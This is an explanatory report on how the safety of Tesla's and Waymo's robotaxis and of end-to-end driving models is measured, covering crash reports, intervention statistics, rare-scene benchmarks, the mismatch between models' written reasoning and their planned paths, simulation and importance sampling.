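The October figures come from Tesla's own safety report and the Texas vehicle register, as compiled in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, and a million about six weeks later. About two thirds of the 3.1 million miles were therefore driven in September and October, and 68% of them were in Austin. Waymo's fleet covered 3.1 million miles every eleven days in late 2025.

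### Why a supervised record does not measure unsupervised safety

Suppose, for illustration, that a driving system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, that the human catches 99% of these errors and that every error the human misses ends in a crash. The supervised car crashes once every million miles. Without the human, it crashes once every 10,000 miles. With e for the number of dangerous errors per mile and c for the share that the human catches,

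supervised crash rate = e × (1 − c).

Crash statistics from supervised driving give only the result of this multiplication, and very different systems can produce the same result. The numbers in the table are again made up.

| Miles between dangerous errors | Share the human catches | Miles between crashes, supervised | Miles between crashes, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 million | 10,000 |
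| 100,000 | 99% | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 50% | 2 million | 1 million |

The systems in the first and third rows have identical supervised records, although one makes ten times as many errors as the other. Driving more supervised miles would not tell them apart, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same combined rate.

A Belgian test of Tesla's supervised software, described in Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, found errors that do not appear in crash statistics. On one drive, the software tried four times to overtake the same cyclist on a street where overtaking cyclists is illegal, and the driver aborted each attempt. It also broke the speed limit in 55% of the tests in 30 km/h zones, averaging 44 km/h.

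A supervised record can also understate how safe a robotaxi would be. Customers use the software wherever they like, while Tesla can restrict its robotaxis to streets where the software does well. But a company has to show that its robotaxis are safer with evidence from those streets, and the supervised total includes everywhere customers drive.

### Fading attention and miles between interventions

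People tend to catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff screen luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

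Neither experiment involved driving, and a car drifting towards a barrier is easier to notice than a pointer that skips a step. But a driver whose car has made no serious mistake for months is waiting for something far rarer than one event in a hundred. The driver also has to realise that the car isn't about to brake by itself, which leaves less time to react. If better software makes people less attentive, a company can move from the first row of the table to the third, and its crash rate will not show the improvement. Removing the human at that point would still make crashes ten times as frequent.

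The California DMV requires companies with testing permits to report every year how often a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. Unlike crash counts, these intervention counts include the errors that people caught, but interventions differ enormously in importance. If one car's drivers step in every 1,000 miles and one intervention in 100 prevents a crash, the car would crash every 100,000 miles without a human. If another car's drivers step in every 5,000 miles and one intervention in five prevents a crash, that car would crash every 25,000 miles without a human, even though it goes five times as far between interventions.

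Nervous drivers and difficult routes also lower the number of miles between interventions, and a company can raise it by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in. Errors that the driver doesn't notice aren't counted. The measure becomes more useful if engineers replay each intervention in simulation to estimate what the car would have done next, though the accuracy of that estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

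### Seventeen crashes with a monitor aboard

Tesla kept the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes confidential until May 2026, when NHTSA published them for all 17 crashes reported between July 2025 and March 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the descriptions and attributes eight of the crashes to other road users, seven to the driving system hitting something, and two to remote drivers.

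Most of the crashes were minor, with an average speed of 5.9 mph. In six of the eight crashes attributed to others, the Tesla was stopped, often at a red light or a stop sign. One monitor reported minor pain after an SUV hit a car from behind.

The driving system's seven contacts were more varied. Its cars reversed into a wooden pole and a kerb, and clipped their mirrors on a parked tow truck and a trailer hitch that stuck into the street. One drove into a metal chain at the entrance to a parking lot. Another punctured a tyre on uneven pavement, then touched a kerb while pulling over. A car travelling at 27 mph braked and swerved for a dog but still hit it, and the dog ran away.

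All 17 cars had a monitor aboard, including those that crashed after Tesla had begun removing monitors. The reports therefore describe supervised driving, although Tesla filed them under automated driving systems, as NHTSA's rules allow. The seven contacts are errors that the monitors failed to prevent. Estimating how the cars would have done without monitors would also require data on the errors that the monitors did prevent, which crash reports don't include.

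### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla, unlike Waymo and Zoox, lets its remote staff drive a stuck car. In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward and its monitor asked for help. A remote driver took over, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) reported a third crash of this kind, in Houston in July 2026.

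Infobae's *Tesla admite que registró dos accidentes de robotaxis conducidos por teleoperadores* (2026) noted that both Austin crashes occurred within the 10 mph limit that Tesla had described to lawmakers. The limit probably kept the damage small.

Remote drivers caused two of the nine crashes in which the Tesla hit something and no other road user was to blame. They presumably drive only a tiny fraction of the miles, so remote driving may be far riskier per mile than automated driving. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since remote drivers take over only where the driving system has already failed. Tesla doesn't disclose how often they take over, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

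These crashes also affect how much of the driving can be called "unsupervised". A car that gets stuck and waits for a person to steer it has not completed the trip by itself. If the person then hits a fence, the person is at fault, but they were steering only because the software could not continue without help.

### The Cybercab's first two months

By mid-November 2026, federal files listed eight Cybercab crashes. Four occurred in the Austin robotaxi operation, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). A driver backed into one Cybercab, and a pickup hit another from behind. In August, before the public launch, a Cybercab with a monitor aboard drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a parking lot.

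In the fourth crash, a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge in a parking lot, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the kerb at up to 3 mph. The crash was minor because nobody was in the way. Even at that speed, the car could have killed a toddler on the sidewalk, and no supervisor was there to stop it.

The other four crashes, all in September, involved Cybercabs that Tesla had fitted with steering wheels for test drivers. One Cybercab hit a passenger car on a highway in Philadelphia at 53 mph. Two of the crashes caused minor injuries, and one of the injured people went to hospital. Tesla withheld the descriptions, so the public files don't show who was at fault or whether the test driver tried to intervene.

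Tesla reported these four as crashes of a Level 2 system. But NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a prototype meant to drive itself as an automated driving system, even with a safety operator aboard. The test cars may have been running the customer software, which would explain the Level 2 classification. Either way, the fastest and most harmful Cybercab crashes are missing from the file people usually consult for robotaxis.

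NHTSA also opened an investigation of the Cybercab on 3 September, the day the car launched, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and concerns their certification rather than crashes. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA wants to know how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some safety standards don't apply to a car without conventional controls.

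Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, and whether it meets federal safety standards could limit the size of the fleet. A vehicle that doesn't meet them needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said the Cybercab isn't subject to that limit. But Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, says the car doesn't comply under any reasonable reading of the rules. Zoox, whose robotaxis also lack a steering wheel, obtained an exemption in August.

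In a second federal inquiry, NHTSA began reviewing a petition on 9 October that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones and includes three videos as evidence (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The agency has recorded no related crashes and has yet to decide whether to investigate. If the claim is true, the robotaxis have the same fault that the Belgian testers found in customers' cars, but with nobody aboard to slow them down.

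### Comparing the robotaxis with human drivers

By early 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin over about 800,000 miles, according to Particle News, or one per 57,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) gives the human average as one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one crash of any kind per 200,000. Tesla's cars therefore crashed about nine times as often as human drivers if one counts only police-reported human crashes, or about three and a half times as often if one counts all human crashes.

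Both ratios are probably too harsh. Few drivers report touching a kerb at 2 mph, but a robotaxi company may have to. For an automated driving system, NHTSA's order covers crashes with more than about $1,000 in property damage, and some smaller ones, such as those that involve no other vehicle. For a supervised system, it covers only crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. Under the criteria for supervised systems, Tesla would not have had to report at least 14 of the 17 Austin crashes if they had happened in a customer's car.

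The mileage is also uncertain. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report their mileage or fleet size to the agency, so outsiders must combine crash reports with whatever mileage a company chooses to announce. Tesla's robotaxi crash reports rose from 22 in July to 43 by November. Dividing the 21 new reports by the new unsupervised miles would give the wrong crash rate, because the reports include cars with monitors, which Tesla's mileage excludes.

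In its October safety report, Tesla claimed that its unsupervised cars had injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury collisions over that distance, 4.1 collisions with airbags and 0.52 with a pedestrian or cyclist. If a fleet expects m collisions and they occur at random, the probability that it has none is

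P(0) = e^(−m),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

| Type of collision | Expected with human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have had none |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 9.1 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 59% |

The first two rows favour Tesla if its estimates for human drivers are fair. The record on pedestrians and cyclists provides almost no evidence yet. Even the injury figure was weak evidence in July, when Tesla first advertised its clean record. By Tesla's own estimates, human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of injuring nobody over 380,000 miles.

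Tesla's injury count leaves out every collision in which the robotaxi didn't make the first contact. In one, a vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a stationary robotaxi, and an occupant of the SUV went to hospital. It is reasonable not to blame the robotaxi for that, but the comparison favors Tesla if the estimate for human drivers includes people hurt by somebody else's mistake. If half of the 9.1 collisions are of that kind, the chance of a clean record rises from 1 in 9,000 to about 1%, which weakens Tesla's result but doesn't overturn it.

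A crash in Dallas raises a separate doubt about Tesla's total of zero. In September, a Tesla robotaxi with two riders drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one rider claimed to have sought medical care. The federal report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, classifies the injury as minor with hospitalisation. Tesla may have left the case out because a monitor was aboard or because it didn't accept the rider's claim. That total depends on such decisions, though one or two injuries would still be well below 9.1.

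A crash is also less likely to injure someone when the car is empty, as Koopman argued in *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026). At least eight of the 17 earlier crashes involved a Tesla without a passenger.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla claims that cars using its supervised system travel 5.3 million miles between major collisions, compared with 660,000 for the average US driver. It has also described the system as 10 times safer than people. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reported that US senators wanted evidence.

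The figure for the average driver is unreliable. In an earlier safety report it was about 505,000 miles, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. American drivers are unlikely to have become 30% safer between two of Tesla's reports, so most of the change probably comes from how the figure is calculated.

Tesla now divides all the miles driven in the United States by the number of vehicles involved in crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. A car with only a scratched bumper counts if the other car was towed. Tesla's discussion of the data suggests that it counts its own cars only when airbags or other restraints deploy. If so, human drivers look worse than they should. Tesla acknowledges that crashes not reported to the police make human drivers look better than they should.

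Tesla prefers to compare Teslas using its supervised driving system with Teslas that people drive themselves, since the cars and recording equipment are the same. This is a better test, but drivers choose when to use the system and take over when a scene gets difficult, so manual miles are probably harder on average. Even a perfect comparison would measure the software together with an attentive human.

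Tesla deserves credit for being able to detect crashes remotely. Ford learned two weeks late, from a social media post, of a fatal crash involving its supervised system, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. A manufacturer with good data connections will report more crashes than one without, so a high count in the federal files can partly reflect better reporting.

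### Cameras and the customer fleet

Musk has long argued that people drive using their eyes, so cameras and a good enough neural network should be sufficient. He has also argued that a car with several kinds of sensor needs a way to resolve conflicting readings. Cameras are also cheap enough for Tesla to put in every car it sells, and the company has indicated that the Cybercab could eventually cost less than $30,000.

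Tesla's strongest argument is the size of its customer fleet, which drove about 29 million supervised miles a day in spring 2026. In the made-up city with 10,000 kinds of hazard, Tesla's customers would meet a given kind every three or four days, instead of every 50 weeks. In Koopman's harsher case, the average wait would fall from more than 900 years to less than ten.

A hazard that a car meets on the road is useful to Tesla only if the company finds out about it. When a driver takes over, that flags the moment for Tesla's engineers, which is an advantage of supervised driving. But if the driver misses a software mistake and it causes no harm, it may go unnoticed among billions of routine miles. The customer fleet is therefore much more useful for finding errors than for proving that few remain. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo has called the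 plan to develop driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". The made-up error rates above show how the plan could seem closer to success than it is, since a system that needs help only every 10,000 miles would seem nearly finished to its owner.

The objection to relying on cameras alone is that the software has to infer distances from the image instead of measuring them with lidar, and inferring them is harder in glare, darkness or heavy rain. Poor distance estimates could explain several of the Austin crashes, in which the cars misjudged small gaps beside a tow truck, a hitch and a pole. A blind spot near the bumper, or planning software that left too little room, could equally explain them.

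Waymo's cars carry lidar but have also hit chains and gates, which led to a recall in 2025, according to Infobae. Lidar probably wouldn't have helped the Cybercab with the water-filled pothole either, since it can't measure the depth of water. The crash reports so far don't settle the dispute over lidar.

Bad weather would be a better test, but Tesla's unsupervised cars had driven only 113,000 miles in rain by 18 October. At the injury rate Tesla assumes for human drivers, they would have had a 72% chance of driving that far without injuring anyone.

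## Tests built from rare driving situations

Tesla's unsupervised cars had driven too few miles in rain by October 2026 to show whether they handle it safely, and most hazards are far rarer than rain. Researchers therefore search large archives of recorded driving for rare situations and test models on those alone. These tests are good for comparing models in difficult scenes but much worse for showing how often a car would fail on the road.

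### How Waymo selected its scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 segments showing situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds add up to about 22 hours. A car would have to drive round the clock for roughly eight years to encounter 22 hours of such situations. Each segment includes images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight on. The model uses these to plan the next five seconds of driving.

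Waymo's software had already labelled the objects, lanes and movements in its recordings. Engineers wrote rules to search these labels for nine kinds of situation, such as a route change caused by construction or a vehicle cutting across the car's lane, and they used Gemini to look for unusual objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* gives the figure as 0.003%, which doesn't match this calculation.

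The search criteria include flooded roads, construction closures and people directing traffic, all of which caused trouble for Waymo's cars in 2026. But a rule that relies on labels can't find a scene if the labelling software missed the relevant object.

### Scoring paths that nobody drove

Researchers have usually scored a planned path by its average distance from the path the recorded driver took, but this can rank a worse plan above a better one. Suppose a mattress lies in the lane and the driver passed it on the left. A plan that passes it just as safely on the right may end up four metres from the recorded path, while a plan that clips the mattress may be only one metre off and so score better. The recorded driver may also have driven poorly. *GRAVA* (2026) points out that a recording may show overcautious waiting, in which case a model that safely goes sooner gets a worse score.

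Waymo instead relies on trained raters, who first find the moment when the hazard becomes visible. Software generates up to 64 possible paths and narrows them to about a dozen varied ones. The raters pick three of these, including at least one good one. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when faults combine.

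A model's plan rarely coincides with a rated path, so the score allows a margin. Let s be the rated path's score and r the plan's distance from that path divided by the margin, using whichever is larger of the sideways and lengthwise ratios. The plan receives

s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0).

Five seconds ahead, the margin is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise at 25 mph or more, and smaller at lower speeds. A plan within the margin of a 10-point path gets all 10 points. If the plan is 2.16 metres to the side, which is 1.2 times the 1.8-metre margin, the score falls to 6.3. The plan keeps its best result among the three rated paths, averaged over three and five seconds ahead. The final score is never below 4.

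Because of this floor, a plan to drive much too slowly can get the same 4 points as one that hits a pedestrian. A model that scores 8.1 in every scene also has the same average as one that scores 9 in 82% of scenes and 4 in the rest, but the second model could be far more dangerous without a supervisor.

Human ratings still work better than distance. For the supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026), Waymo ran rated paths in a simulator where other road users react to the car. The path the raters scored highest matched the simulator's best path 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path chosen by distance and the 33% expected from choosing one of three paths at random. The experiment supports the raters' judgement, but it tested only rated paths, so it didn't check how the formula treats plans that fall between them.

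The table shows the three highest published scores and a selection of lower ones.

| Model | Produces language | Rater score | Average distance from the best-rated path over 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | Yes | 8.14 | Not reported |
| GGDriver | No | 8.11 | 2.68 m |
| DriveMA | Yes | 8.08 | 2.66 m |
| RAP | No | 8.04 | 2.65 m |
| FROST-Drive | No | 7.86 | 3.57 m |
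| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 | 2.96 m |

FROST-Drive has the largest distance error in the table but beats AutoVLA by 0.3 points.

### Models that reason about a scene

Alpamayo, DriveMA and AutoVLA are vision-language-action models, which take camera images, describe in words the scene and what the car should do, and plan a path. Developers usually start with a model already trained on a wide range of images and text, then train it on driving.

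This general knowledge may help in situations missing from the driving data. Suppose the car is following a lorry with a loose ladder on its roof. The driving recordings may not contain a falling ladder, but the model has learned about ladders, ropes and badly tied loads from other sources. It might write that the ladder could fall and the car should drop back, then plan a slower path. A network trained only on recorded driving would need a similar example in its training data.

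The Waymo scores don't show a clear advantage for language. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) adjusted how strongly Alpamayo's written reasoning influences its path and got the top score, 8.135. GGDriver, a small network that produces no words, scored 8.110. It proposes 64 paths and then examines the parts of the camera images that each path would cross, which helps it detect a distant pedestrian on a particular path (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026, *GGDriver*). If scores typically vary by two points from scene to scene, chance alone would move an average over the 1,505 test scenes by about 0.05, so the gap of 0.025 between the two models is too small to show which is better.

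*DriveMA* (2026) gives better evidence that language helps driving. Its model outputs a simple driving action in words, and training rewards it when the planned path matches that action. In other models, the words and the path often don't match. DriveMA scored 8.079, the record at the time.

### Plans that contradict the stated reasoning

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes that the right side of its lane is closed, so it will slow down and steer slightly left. But it then plans a path that goes straight on at the same speed.

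KITScenes LongTail measures how often a driving model's planned path matches its written reasoning. It has 1,000 nine-second scenes from two years of driving in south-west Germany, including construction zones, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at over 100 km/h. A classifier extracts the steering and speed actions from the model's reasoning, once for the first three seconds of the plan and once for the last two. The test then compares these four actions with the planned path. All four matched in 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model.

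The standard is strict because a model fails a scene if one of its four actions doesn't match. Alpamayo 2, the best planner of the ten models, matched 56% of individual actions but matched all four in only 14% of scenes.

KITScenes also scores plans by comparing them with several reference paths. A plan gets up to 10 points for driving like the expert, 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash. A plan that resembles none of the reference paths gets 3.5. Alpamayo 2 had the highest average, 5.06, but its median was 3.5. In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026), models trained on recordings from Boston also had large errors on KITScenes, especially at night and when overtaking or changing lanes.

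Wagner and colleagues then tested whether the models' stated actions were better than their planned paths. They converted the stated actions into paths using a simple model of how a car steers and accelerates. This raised the average scores of eight of the ten models. AutoVLA's score rose from 3.13 to 3.90, while Alpamayo 2's fell to 4.69. The researchers conclude that these models reason better than they drive. Part of the gain may instead come from the simple car model, which always produces a smooth, drivable path. The weakest planners gained most, which fits this explanation.

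Removing the reasoning made little difference. Alpamayo 2 scored 5.10 without it, and three other models changed by less than 0.2 points. When the researchers turned the reasoning into nonsense, the two Alpamayo models still planned mostly sensible paths. As a group, the driving models that reason scored higher than the three that don't, with averages of 3.1 to 5.1 against 2.7 to 3.5. But if the models that reason do almost as well with their reasoning removed, their advantage probably comes from their size or training data.

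The reasoning is only weakly linked to the car's path, so it is also of limited use as an explanation. Engineers who read it after a crash could look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Reasoning during training and while driving

Written reasoning may be more useful for teaching a model than for driving. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *nuReasoning* with 20,000 clips from the robotaxi developer Motional. According to Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, the clips total 105 hours, which Motional selected from 10,000 hours of human driving. That is about 1%, so Motional's definition of a rare situation is much looser than Waymo's.

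Gemini 3.1 Pro first graded the difficulty of front-camera video clips from 1 to 10. A clip with an unusual object got a high grade only if the object changed how the car drove. Experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them, so Gemini's choices were mostly sound, but this review didn't measure how many difficult scenes Gemini missed. If Gemini doesn't recognise a hazard, the clip gets a low grade and no expert sees it. A clip could also be left out if the human driver failed to react to the hazard. The test may therefore lack some of the scenes that today's models handle worst.

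Gemini models helped to label where objects were, why the driver acted and what other actions would have risked, and experts checked the driving decisions and alternatives. Huang and colleagues trained the same network on the same clips with and without these labels, then scored its plans as

N × D × (0.3P + 0.2C + 0.5H).

N penalises collisions and D penalises leaving the drivable area, as in the NAVSIM score. P measures progress, C measures comfort, and H measures closeness to the recorded path. H has half of the weight in the brackets, so this score partly brings back the problem that Waymo's raters were meant to solve.

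The labels raised the score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100, the best published result. Alpamayo 1.5, which was not trained on these clips, scored 50.45. The best model scored 96.25% on N, which means that in at least one clip in 27 it planned a collision that would have been its fault. The record may soon change, since Motional planned to announce the winners of a contest on 1,000 hidden scenes in December 2026.

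Reasoning in words while driving did not help. A version that wrote out its reasoning first scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per plan, compared with 70.91 and 0.2 seconds for a comparable version that planned directly. At 40 mph, the car travels about 31 metres in the longer time and 4 metres in the shorter.

The clips include many work zones. When the researchers limited work-zone clips to 20% of the training data, the score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. The limit also left less data overall, but the result fits the view that work zones vary too much for a few examples to cover them.

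### Replay and simulation

The scores for Waymo's scenes, KITScenes and nuReasoning all come from replay, or open-loop testing. The model receives recorded images and plans a path, but the car never follows it. Suppose a model tends to drift 10 cm to the right every second. In replay, each new image comes from where the recorded car was, so the error never builds up. In a closed-loop test, a simulation where the car follows the model's plan, the car is a metre off course after ten seconds and has to recover from a position that good drivers rarely get into.

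The two kinds of test can disagree, as Seo and Joa's work on Alpamayo 1.5 shows. This model builds its path in small steps. At each step, they calculated the change to the path with and without the written reasoning and combined the two:

change = change without reasoning + w × (change with reasoning − change without reasoning).

The reasoning has no influence when w is 0, and the model works as designed when w is 1. Seo and Joa trained a small controller to choose w at each step. They measured its effect by replay and in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and redraws the scene from the car's current position.

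| Influence of the reasoning | Distance cost in replay (lower is better) | Simulated drives passed, out of 300 | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | 1.13 | 243 | 21 |
| Half (w = 0.5) | 1.05 | 254 | 10 |
| Full (w = 1) | 1.17 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 0.98 | 262 | 7 |

In replay, the model did slightly better without its reasoning than with it at full strength. In simulation, removing the reasoning led to eight more collisions. Each drive ran only once per setting, so some of this difference may be due to chance. The simulation result is still the best evidence here that written reasoning can make driving safer, and it is a reason to be careful with the KITScenes result, which relied on replay. It also suggests that a model should follow its reasoning less closely in some scenes than in others.

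Simulation has its own problems. Xu and colleagues chose replay because realistic sensor simulation requires too much computing power. Wagner and colleagues note that reconstructed scenes can contain visual errors, and that images from CARLA, a widely used artificial world, differ greatly from real ones. Other road users must behave realistically. If they only repeat their recorded movements, a car that brakes earlier than the original driver did may be hit from behind by a driver who would have slowed down in real life. Seo and Joa avoided this problem by counting only frontal and side collisions as the car's fault.

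Their simulated drives lasted just ten seconds each. NVIDIA has since opened a contest that measures how long a model can drive in AlpaSim without causing an incident, according to Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

### Mobileye's argument that learning slows in the tail

Large models trained on a great deal of driving data still do poorly in rare scenes. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) attribute this to the fact that each rare case appears only a few times in the data, and that a recording of a common situation shows only one action when several may be right.

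Suppose half of all drivers overtake a slow lorry and half stay behind it. A network that already predicts each choice with 50% probability has nothing more to learn from this situation. But each new recording shows only one choice, and training on it shifts the network's prediction slightly towards that choice. These shifts cancel out on average, but in the meantime they randomly disturb what the network is learning about rare cases, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road.

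Let p be the share of training examples that show the rare case, T the number of training steps and d the number of values that describe each example. The useful signal grows as pT and the random disturbance as √(T/d). The ratio of signal to disturbance is

p√(Td).

The network learns the case reliably only once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes roughly 1/(dp²) steps. The table uses d = 1,000 as an example.

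| Frequency of the rare case | Training steps needed | Times the case appears in them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |

A case that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training. It takes ten times as much training for the case to appear the same number of times, and the network needs ten times as many appearances because more routine driving comes between them.

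How quickly the overall error falls depends on how many very rare cases there are. If the frequency of the i-th most common case is proportional to i^(−β), the error is proportional to T^(−(β−1)/(2β)), where T is the amount of data. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data when β is 2, but about 1,000 times as much when β is 1.25, because more of the risk then lies in very rare cases.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive this for a very simple network and artificial data in which 90% of the examples have answers set by a coin toss. They suspect that larger networks do even worse, but they don't prove it, and they don't measure β for real driving. A β of 1.25 happens to reproduce the slow progress they report for language models. The argument plausibly explains slow learning, but it can't be used to predict how much data a driving system needs.

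Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It competes with companies that rely on scaling up end-to-end models, and it presents its own tool, Meteor, as the better approach.

The proposal is to separate finding failures from fixing them. Instead of the average error over all examples, Mobileye wants to minimise the error in the worst class of scene:

minimise over models the maximum over scene classes s of (average error on variations of s).

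Meteor, which uses a vision-language model, looks for these classes. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's examples, a driving model misses a pedestrian, and Meteor proposes that the model has trouble detecting people whose head or legs are hidden. It then searches Mobileye's recordings for similar cases, such as feet hidden by a car's bonnet, and runs the driving model on them. If the model does much worse than usual, Meteor passes the images on for training. If not, it treats the failure as a one-off. This check matters because some apparent failures are only labelling mistakes, and training on those would make the model worse.

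The idea is sensible, but Mobileye gives no measurements of how much Meteor improves a driving system. The tool can only find types of failure that it can name and find or generate examples of. Minimising the worst error also ignores how often a scene occurs. An aeroplane on the road, one of Mobileye's examples, deserves less effort than a closed lane even if the model handles the aeroplane worse.

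### Importance sampling

A safety test can also concentrate on rare conditions, but then its raw failure rate is too high. A car that fails in 10% of simulated emergencies does not fail on 10% of its trips. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result by how often its conditions occur in real driving. Let p(x) be the real frequency of condition x and q(x) its frequency in the test. With f equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate from n tests is

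failure rate = (1/n) × Σ f_i × p(x_i) / q(x_i).

Suppose dangerous conditions occur on one drive in 1,000, and engineers run 1,000 simulated drives, half of them under those conditions.

| Conditions | Share of real drives | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Contribution to the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 50 of 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 of 500 | 0 |

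The raw failure rate is 5%, but the weighted estimate is one failure in 10,000 drives. If the engineers had chosen 1,000 drives at random, they would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

A single failure among the 500 ordinary drives would have raised the estimate to about 1 in 480, because each of those drives represents so much real driving. Even with no failures, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in ordinary conditions is below about 0.6%. The method therefore measures the risk from known dangers efficiently, but it takes many more tests to show that nothing else is wrong.

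DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a more refined version. After each test, software updates its estimate of the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, then tests more often on the unsafe side. It keeps some ordinary tests in case the boundary is wrong. In simulations of a car following another that brakes, this gave steadier estimates than random testing. DNV, which sells safety assurance, acknowledges that the result depends on the simulator and on the assumed frequencies. In the example above, if dangerous conditions actually occur on one drive in 200, the true risk is five times the risk estimate.

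The published scores for Waymo's scenes, KITScenes and nuReasoning aren't weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs in real driving. Weighting them would require those frequencies, and Waymo has given only a total for its collection. A score of 8.135 therefore can't be converted into failures per mile.

Weighting also doesn't resolve Koopman's objection that a simulator tests only what somebody has thought of. Suppose a simulator contains thousands of cut-ins, sudden stops and wet roads but no traffic breaks. However many tests the engineers run, its estimate won't include the risk that a car will try to overtake the police during a traffic break.

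## Waymo's crash record and what it can prove

Public roads contain hazards that nobody thought to simulate. Waymo has by far the largest record of driving on these roads without supervision. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Waymo's public safety data. Tesla announced 10 million robotaxi miles in December, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that some may have been supervised.

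Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts all of its own crashes, regardless of who caused them.

| Crashes in which | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
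| Someone reported an injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

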